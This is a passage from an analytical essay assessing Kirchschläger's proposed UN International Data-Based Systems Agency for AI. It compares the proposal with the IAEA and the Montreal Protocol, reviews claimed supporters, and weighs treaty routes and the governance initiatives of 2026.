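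The authority OpenAI proposed would avoid much of this problem because its threshold excludes ordinary uses. The IDA has no threshold, so it faces the objection in full. Brundage thinks inspectors could track the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, because each requires billions of dollars of investment. He thinks the top hundred would be much harder to track, and the top thousand harder still. An agency that had to approve every data-based system would have to track far more than a thousand. It would also judge credit-scoring programs that banking supervisors already examine and diagnostic software that already needs approval as a medical device.

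Kirchschläger himself uses a version of this argument to reject the aviation body ICAO as a model, since AI affects every sector. His best reply would be that human rights also apply in every sector, so a single standard could cover a bank in one country and a hospital in another, even where no competent regulator exists. That is a good reason for common rules, but a weaker one for having one body examine every product.

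The IDA could reduce this burden by checking whether national regulators apply the human rights standard properly and leaving individual products to them. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar organisation, which would certify whole jurisdictions. Belfield contrasts this earlier proposal with his own agency, which would monitor companies and data centres. Kirchschläger's wish to support national authorities is compatible with the jurisdictional design, but one of the models for Trager's organisation is ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency.

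The objection that private companies dominate AI applies less to the IDA. Digital Watch's summary lists this dominance among the differences between AI and nuclear technology, and the IAEA does deal mainly with governments. Kirchschläger's IDA would let companies join, require reports from them, and fine them directly. His proposal therefore changes the nuclear model where it most obviously needed changing, although companies could still choose not to join.

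The IDA also avoids most of Horowitz and Kahn's objection about strategic value. They argue that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, while AI becomes useful by degrees, so a non-proliferation regime for AI has no obvious threshold to enforce. Kirchschläger's main test is whether a system violates human rights, which both weak and strong systems can do. The objection still applies to his ban on "super-data-based systems", because someone would have to decide when a system becomes "super".

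### When inspectors find a violation

In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024), Wasil accepts that inspectors can uncover violations but asks what happens next, since the IAEA can only report them. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which he wrote with colleagues, makes the same point about the IAEA's powers. He gives the example of Iran, where whistleblowers revealed a secret nuclear programme. The IAEA investigated and reported a violation, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. Negotiations led to the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections. Although the inspectors had done their work, the deal was badly weakened when the United States, after a change of government, withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions.

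Wasil's other cases, Syria and Russia, concern the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has a structure similar to the IAEA's. The OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia's support for Syria in the Security Council prevented tougher measures. When the United States accused Russian forces of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, the OPCW did not open an official investigation.

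Brundage draws a similar lesson from the strikes on Iran in June 2025. Hardly anyone disputed the IAEA's main findings, he writes, but "bombs are still falling". He adds that inspectors can measure uranium enrichment more easily than they can tell whether a government has decided to build a weapon, and that it may be just as hard to tell whether an AI company has quietly switched off a safety feature. He also argues that there may be less time to react. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, while some dangerous changes to an AI system might take hours or minutes. The speed of such changes also matters for the IDA's approvals, because a company can change an approved app with an overnight update.

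Inspection can still be useful despite these objections. Afina and Lewis reject the analogy, but they call the IAEA's safeguards "extraordinarily successful" apart from Iraq in the late 1980s, and credit the agency with helping to reverse most of the violations it found. Wasil thinks that trusted findings can help diplomacy even when enforcement is uncertain, and that an agreement could be worth having even if it held for only a few decades.

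Kirchschläger's account of the IAEA's enforcement power is inconsistent. In the *Data & Policy* article he praises the agency as an "institution with teeth", but in the T20 brief of the same year he and Ahmed list "limited enforcement mechanisms" among its shortcomings. They suggest more robust enforcement through binding international agreements, but Iran was already bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its safeguards agreement. Powerful states lacked a lasting consensus on how to respond, and another treaty would not create one.

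The IDA would be about as weak against states as the IAEA is. It could fine a government a share of its annual budget but would have no way to collect the money. Belfield's proposal for an International AI Agency is more practical. The agency would certify national rules on frontier AI, and countries without certification could not import advanced chips. Exporters could enforce this import ban without a Security Council resolution, as long as chips remained scarce.

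Market approval would give the IDA similar leverage over companies. If the countries where a firm sells its products agreed to honour the agency's refusals, the firm would automatically lose customers there when it was refused approval.

### Borrowing methods from the IAEA

The debate is usually about copying the whole IAEA, but it is possible to copy only some of its methods. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, a paper for the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, takes no side on whether to create an IAEA for AI. She examined 24 tools the IAEA uses for "state evaluation", its roughly annual judgement on whether a country is keeping its commitments. For each, she looked for an AI equivalent and asked how feasible it would be technically, institutionally and politically, and how soon it could start.

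The IAEA draws on what states report, what its inspectors collect and what it learns from other sources, and then compares them. A false report may survive one check but is less likely to survive all of them. Krawec discusses three tools in detail:

- **Open-source database (high feasibility).** The IAEA's system collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and software ranks them by relevance before analysts review them. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission.
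- **Voluntary reporting (medium feasibility).** States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require. AI developers already publish documents on their models' capabilities and risks and could add incidents and the results of safety tests.
- **Physical inventory (low feasibility).** Nuclear facilities list all their material. Data centres could list their chips and other hardware in confidence, but only if some authority had the power to demand it.

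The tool closest to traditional safeguards therefore depends most on a new agency. The database would suit the IDA's broad remit better than counting hardware, because it can cover small products as well as large ones. In the Lensa case, such a system would have picked up the press reports that brought the nude images to public attention, but it could not have prevented the harm they described. Kirchschläger also expects the IDA to use data-based systems in its own work, and the IAEA's software is a small-scale example of how that might help.

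### What market approval changes

The objections affect the IDA and narrower agencies differently:

| Objection | An agency for frontier models only | The IDA |
|---|---|---|
| AI has no countable material | Serious, but chips are a partial substitute | More serious for monitoring, because most systems need no special chips; less so for market approval |
| AI has too many uses | Manageable with a threshold | More serious, because there is no threshold |
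| Private companies lead the field | Depends on the design | Less serious, because companies can join and apply directly |
| Powerful states can block enforcement | Applies in full | Applies in full against states; less against companies that need market access |
| Nobody has shown how AI would cause a catastrophe | Affects the main reason for the agency | Mostly irrelevant to existing human rights violations |

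The last objection comes from *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Stewart, 2023), which argued that researchers had not yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world, and that states act together only after they agree on what the threat is. Afina and Lewis also saw no hard evidence of an existential risk in 2023, and they worried that such fears were drawing attention away from harm to minorities and other vulnerable groups. The IDA would deal with that kind of harm, so the objection applies less to it. Kirchschläger weakens this advantage when he and Ahmed rate the dangers of AI above those of nuclear weapons, a comparison that the case for market approval does not depend on.

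Market approval also requires the applicant to provide the evidence, whereas safeguards inspectors must look for whatever a state has hidden. The lack of a countable material therefore matters less for the IDA's first function, market approval, than for its second.

Several critics of the nuclear analogy recommend licensing. Afina and Lewis suggest a body like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with staged releases, audits and risk assessments, and Horowitz and Kahn also cite the FDA as a model. But neither pair proposes a worldwide licensing authority. Afina and Lewis would base an international agency on the IPCC, the climate panel that Kirchschläger rejects as a model. These arguments support the work he wants the IDA to do more strongly than they support giving that work to a single UN agency.

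Licensing would also miss a company that keeps a model for its own research, an army that builds one for itself, or a person who runs downloaded weights at home, because none of them would need a licence. To find them, the IDA would have to rely on inspections, but it would have no equivalent of uranium, which IAEA inspections depend on.

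## Who supports the IDA, and whether states would create it

Kirchschläger and his university claim other supporters besides Altman and Guterres: two popes, the Dalai Lama, the UN's human rights chief and a group of former heads of state. The Dalai Lama is the only one of these who may have endorsed the IDA by name. The others asked for something like it or, in some cases, something much weaker.

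### People who named the IDA and people who wanted something similar

In his 2025 article, Kirchschläger writes that the Dalai Lama supports the IDA because it would further human rights, peace and sustainability. Kirchschläger cites "IDA 2025", apparently the campaign's own material. The University of Lucerne made the same claim in April 2025, but the Dalai Lama himself does not seem to have published anything about the agency. If he does support it, his support could hurt the proposal's chances with China, which regards him as a separatist and whose consent a global agency would need.

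The proposal closest in substance to the IDA came from the Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela. On 31 May 2023 they called for "a new international AI safety agency" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA, and for guardrails to keep AI use consistent with human rights treaties. The signatories included Ban Ki-moon, Guterres's predecessor, and two former UN High Commissioners for Human Rights. But their first concern was that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and they did not propose requiring approval before products are sold.

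In *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*, Robinson repeated the demand as chair of the Elders after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. That October, the Elders (2024) urged governments to carry out what they had just agreed at the UN, including a scientific panel and a global dialogue. In their 2026 call to action, the Elders asked for a more inclusive dialogue. They have not withdrawn the idea of an agency, but they seem to have shifted towards proposals that governments might accept.

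Kirchschläger is right that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, proposed human rights-based systems in a speech on 12 July 2023. But he reads too much into the speech when he writes that Türk also proposed moves towards an institution like the IDA. In *Artificial intelligence must be based on human rights*, Türk (2023) criticised rules that leave developers to assess their own risks. He wanted human rights built into every stage of a system's life, and a ban or suspension for systems that cannot comply. The only institution he suggested exploring was an advisory body that would publish its deliberations and make recommendations. Such a body resembles the climate panel, which Kirchschläger rejects as a model.

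Türk went further on 7 September 2026, when he called for global safeguards, independent checks and agreed limits, according to *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'* (Katanich, 2026). *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that he asked the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on the limits. Those countries could agree on limits without a UN agency.

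Kirchschläger can draw more support from Pope Francis. In *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, Francis (2023) urged states to adopt a binding treaty on the development and use of AI. He thought international organisations could play a "decisive role" in reaching agreements and coordinating their enforcement. He also wanted human dignity to be a criterion for evaluating technologies before anyone uses them, which is the principle behind market approval. He was more cautious about institutions, wanting to strengthen the bodies that examine ethical problems and to set up new ones only if necessary.

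Kirchschläger's article describes Francis's message fairly, crediting him with support for binding rules and an institution to enforce them. The University of Lucerne presented this as support for the IDA, which Francis did not mention, and then extended the claim to his successor, Leo XIV. The university's *Op-Ed* (2026), a notice on a newspaper article by Kirchschläger, says that Leo "continues the support" for the IDA in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal papal letter on Church teaching), published in May 2026.

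The Vatican's diplomats have not used the encyclical to call for the agency either. In New York on 19 June, the Holy See (2026) welcomed the UN's new scientific panel but did not call for an agency. It quoted Leo's view that ethical judgement must examine how a system is designed as well as how people use it. Leo's point about design supports Kirchschläger's human rights standard more than the agency he proposes.

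Kirchschläger also quotes Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who called for a regulator "something like" the IAEA in a 2023 book with Michael Bhaskar. Suleyman wanted it to limit what work people undertake and mediate among national licensing efforts, but avoid "overreach". He assumed that countries would do the licensing.

In April 2024 the IDA also became a "Champion" in the prize contest of the UN's World Summit on the Information Society. The University of Lucerne announced a "UN prize" in June, but Champions are the contest's runners-up, and the public helps to choose them in an online vote. *International Data-Based Systems Agency* (2024), the entry on the website of ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, repeats Kirchschläger's arguments almost word for word, so it is the applicant's description, not ITU's assessment. The honour is evidence of interest among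 people who follow digital policy, but it does not commit governments to anything.

On 18 August 2026 Leo XIV appointed Kirchschläger as one of twelve new consultors to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, the Vatican department that deals with peace, justice, health and human rights. Consultors serve for five years and offer expert opinions, according to the Dicastery's *The Holy Father appoints new Consultors to the Dicastery* (2026). The University of Lucerne's *Pope appoints Peter G. Kirchschläger as advisor to the Vatican* (2026) reports that he looks forward to contributing on the regulation of AI. He can now propose the IDA within the Vatican, but neither the Dicastery nor the university mentioned it when announcing the appointment. The Holy See is also only an observer at the UN, with no vote in the General Assembly.

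### Nuclear restraint and the ozone layer

Kirchschläger calls the IDA realistic because humanity has limited dangerous technologies before. He argues that after building and using the atomic bomb, people "massively restricted" nuclear research and development despite overwhelming opposition, mainly thanks to international rules and the IAEA. His other precedent is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, a treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. He credits its "uncompromising enforcement" with slowly closing the ozone hole.

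The nuclear record is less encouraging than Kirchschläger suggests. When the IAEA began work in 1957, three countries had nuclear weapons, with roughly 6,000 warheads in total. By 1986 the world had about 70,000 warheads, and nine countries have the bomb today. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have it by the 1970s, and international control helped to prevent that, as did American security guarantees to allies. But most of the countries that gave up the option of nuclear weapons didn't have any, while the five recognised powers kept their arsenals and weapons laboratories. The IDA's task would be harder, because its rules would most restrict the United States and China, where the leading AI companies are based.

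The Montreal Protocol is a better precedent, though not for the reason Kirchschläger gives. It began with a freeze on CFCs and a plan to halve them by the end of the 1990s, and governments agreed only later to phase them out completely. Each government controls its own companies, and no world agency approves products such as refrigerators. Richer countries help poorer ones pay for the change, and the committee that deals with breaches mostly helps countries to comply again.

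Two of its rules could work well for AI. Members may not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a strong reason to join. Members can also tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that binds all members, without waiting for each parliament to ratify the change. An AI treaty would need something similar because the technology changes every few months.

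But the Montreal Protocol also depended on substitutes. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support limits partly because it expected to sell replacements. Customers did not care which gas kept their food cold. Similarly, the developer of an app that makes nude pictures from childhood photos can sell portraits without that defect. A frontier model that is dangerous because it is good at biology is harder to replace with a safe substitute, because the skill that could help someone make a pathogen is largely the one researchers are paying for.

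### What the United States wanted from the IAEA

Kirchschläger presents the IAEA as a result of humanity's caution. But in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich disputes the simple story that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. Leaders took more than a decade after the war to build the first international nuclear authority, and several of those involved thought they could not prevent the spread anyway.

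President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. According to Röhrlich, he wanted to share civilian technology and keep other countries from getting the bomb, but also to make nuclear development acceptable despite its risks, turn public attention away from its military side and shape the new world order. The Soviet Union came to support strict inspections in the 1960s, largely because it feared a West German bomb. So both superpowers backed the agency mainly as a check on other countries.

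Röhrlich concludes that states adopted the controls they could agree on, even where more foolproof ones existed. In 1946 the US delegate Bernard Baruch had proposed a much stronger UN agency that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, license and inspect the rest, and punish violators without any veto. The Soviet Union would not open itself to inspection while the Americans kept their bombs, and the plan failed. The 2024 blueprint for the IDA, with its power to permit research and its very broad inspections, resembles Baruch's plan more than the IAEA that states finally accepted.

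If states created the IAEA out of self-interest, the IDA also needs to offer powerful states something. Poorer countries would gain from its technical cooperation, as they did from Atoms for Peace. The United States and China might value a check on each other's frontier models, but that doesn't require an agency as broad as the IDA, which would also examine photo apps.

### Resolution or treaty

Kirchschläger's 2025 article asks for an agency "at the UN" without setting out how states would found it. The quickest way would be a General Assembly resolution, which is how the Assembly created UNICEF in 1946 and the UN Environment Programme in 1972. The Assembly could give an IDA a budget and staff, and the agency could advise governments and publish findings. But the Assembly can only make recommendations to states on matters like this, and it has no authority over companies, so it could not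 give the IDA the power to refuse a product or fine anyone.

The Security Council can bind states, so in principle it could order them to enforce an AI agency's decisions. In 1991 it set up a commission to inspect Iraq's weapons programmes, and in 2004 it ordered every state to pass laws that keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other private groups. To issue an order on AI, it would first have to find a threat to international peace, which it might do for a frontier model but hardly for a credit-scoring program. The United States or China could also veto the order. Even if the order passed, the rules would normally apply to companies through national law.

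The remaining option is a treaty, which is how the IAEA was founded. The IAEA's Statute entered into force only after 18 states had ratified it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. The 2024 blueprint for the IDA fits a treaty better than a resolution because it has members ratify a statute.

The Elders also wanted a treaty, and asked that the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, draft it. The Commission usually takes many years to draft a treaty. Government negotiators might be faster, but they took five years to produce the UN's cybercrime convention, which the General Assembly commissioned in 2019 and adopted in 2024.

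States have given one global body, the International Seabed Authority, a power much like the IDA's to approve private projects before they begin, but only in places that belong to no country. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to explore the deep seabed for minerals needs a contract with the Authority and the sponsorship of a member state. The United States never joined the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law instead, and the US subsidiary of a Canadian mining company applied within days. An AI company could likewise seek approval under national law alone if its home government stayed outside the IDA.

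### What governments have done so far

In September 2024, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Guterres had promised the Security Council in 2023, delivered its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The report was a majority consensus of experts who served in a personal capacity. They recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, among other steps, but not an agency. They thought states might need an institution with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Kirchschläger thinks the harm AI already does is reason enough to create one.

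The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. According to the American University of Paris' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the dialogue's output is a summary by its two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia.

The first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew around 4,000 people from more than 170 countries. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) lists as one takeaway from the panel's work that AI has so far caused more human rights violations than human rights benefits, which supports Kirchschläger's starting point. But human rights experts in Geneva stressed that the relevant rights already exist and that the task is to apply them, which national courts and regulators can do too.

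An expert meeting held alongside the dialogue came closer to market approval. A study presented there found common ground among the United States, China, the European Union and five other countries on evaluating models before deployment, protecting their weights and reporting incidents. Participants also discussed the power countries have as buyers of AI, and the campaign against landmines, in which small and medium-sized states worked with civil society. That campaign won a treaty in 1997 without the United States, China or Russia. A group of AI-importing countries could likewise found a smaller IDA and require its approval in their own markets. This may be Kirchschläger's most practical route, but such a group could not stop research in California or Beijing.

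The second session will be in New York in May 2027. No state appears to have proposed the IDA there or in the General Assembly.

The United States is the largest obstacle to creating the IDA. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that his country rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the United States voted against the appointment of the scientific panel's members, even though the panel can only issue reports. According to the Italian news site stol.it, the United States now wants other states to adopt its "Carolina Principles", which rule out new AI laws except for novel uses, and it says China has already signed them.

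China is friendlier to international institutions. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. But it has promoted this mainly as a forum for cooperation and shared development, and has not offered to submit Chinese products to a foreign regulator. Kirchschläger ends his 2025 article with the columnist Thomas Friedman's warning about what will happen unless the United States and China agree on a "trust architecture" for AI.

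Switzerland would be a natural sponsor, since Kirchschläger works there and Geneva hosts many UN bodies. But its government does not seem to have taken up the IDA. In February 2025 it decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and adapt existing laws where necessary. It plans to host the next global AI summit in Geneva in 2027, which would be a good occasion to take up the proposal.

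The UN is also about to lose its best-known advocate of an AI agency. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and he used his last address to the General Assembly to call for curbs on AI. CNA's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026) notes that major powers increasingly bypassed the UN during his tenure. *Why the world is still waiting for its next UN secretary-general* (Kossaify, 2026) reported on 17 November that Guterres's successor was still unknown.

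Two of the eight candidates for UN secretary-general raised AI when they spoke to member states in August, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly holds dialogues with candidates for next secretary-general* (2026). Olara Otunnu of Uganda wanted to make use of its opportunities, and Ivonne A-Baki of Ecuador wanted to safeguard human dignity. In Xinhua's account, neither proposed an AI agency. Argentina had earlier nominated Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, but his job there does not mean he supports a similar agency for AI.

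### Whether the proposals of 2026 help

AI company employees began to ask for much stronger controls in 2026. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* of 28 July, more than 1,100 of them urged the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were worried about AI systems that speed up the building of better AI systems. Market approval would not cover such systems while companies kept them in-house.

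In November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require frontier companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators in their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The power to block training resembles the IDA's power to prohibit research, but a national government would hold it, and only over frontier companies. Even this narrower plan faces resistance in Washington. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

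Britain's initiative is international but much softer. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a group of large economies whose agreements are not normally legally binding. Burnham has not proposed that a UN body license anything.

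These plans make some international control of frontier AI more likely and could lead to part of what Kirchschläger wants. If several countries start to license the training of frontier models, they will need a way to trust one another's decisions. An agency like Belfield's, which would certify national rules, could provide it. But such an agency would have little to do with photo apps or credit scoring, and governments that had signed a compact might see less need for a new treaty.

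The compact promises independent checks, and in 2027 Kirchschläger could still ask G20 members to apply them to human rights as well as to catastrophic risks. He and Ahmed already wrote for the G20's think tanks in 2024. But he still needs a government willing to propose the IDA itself.
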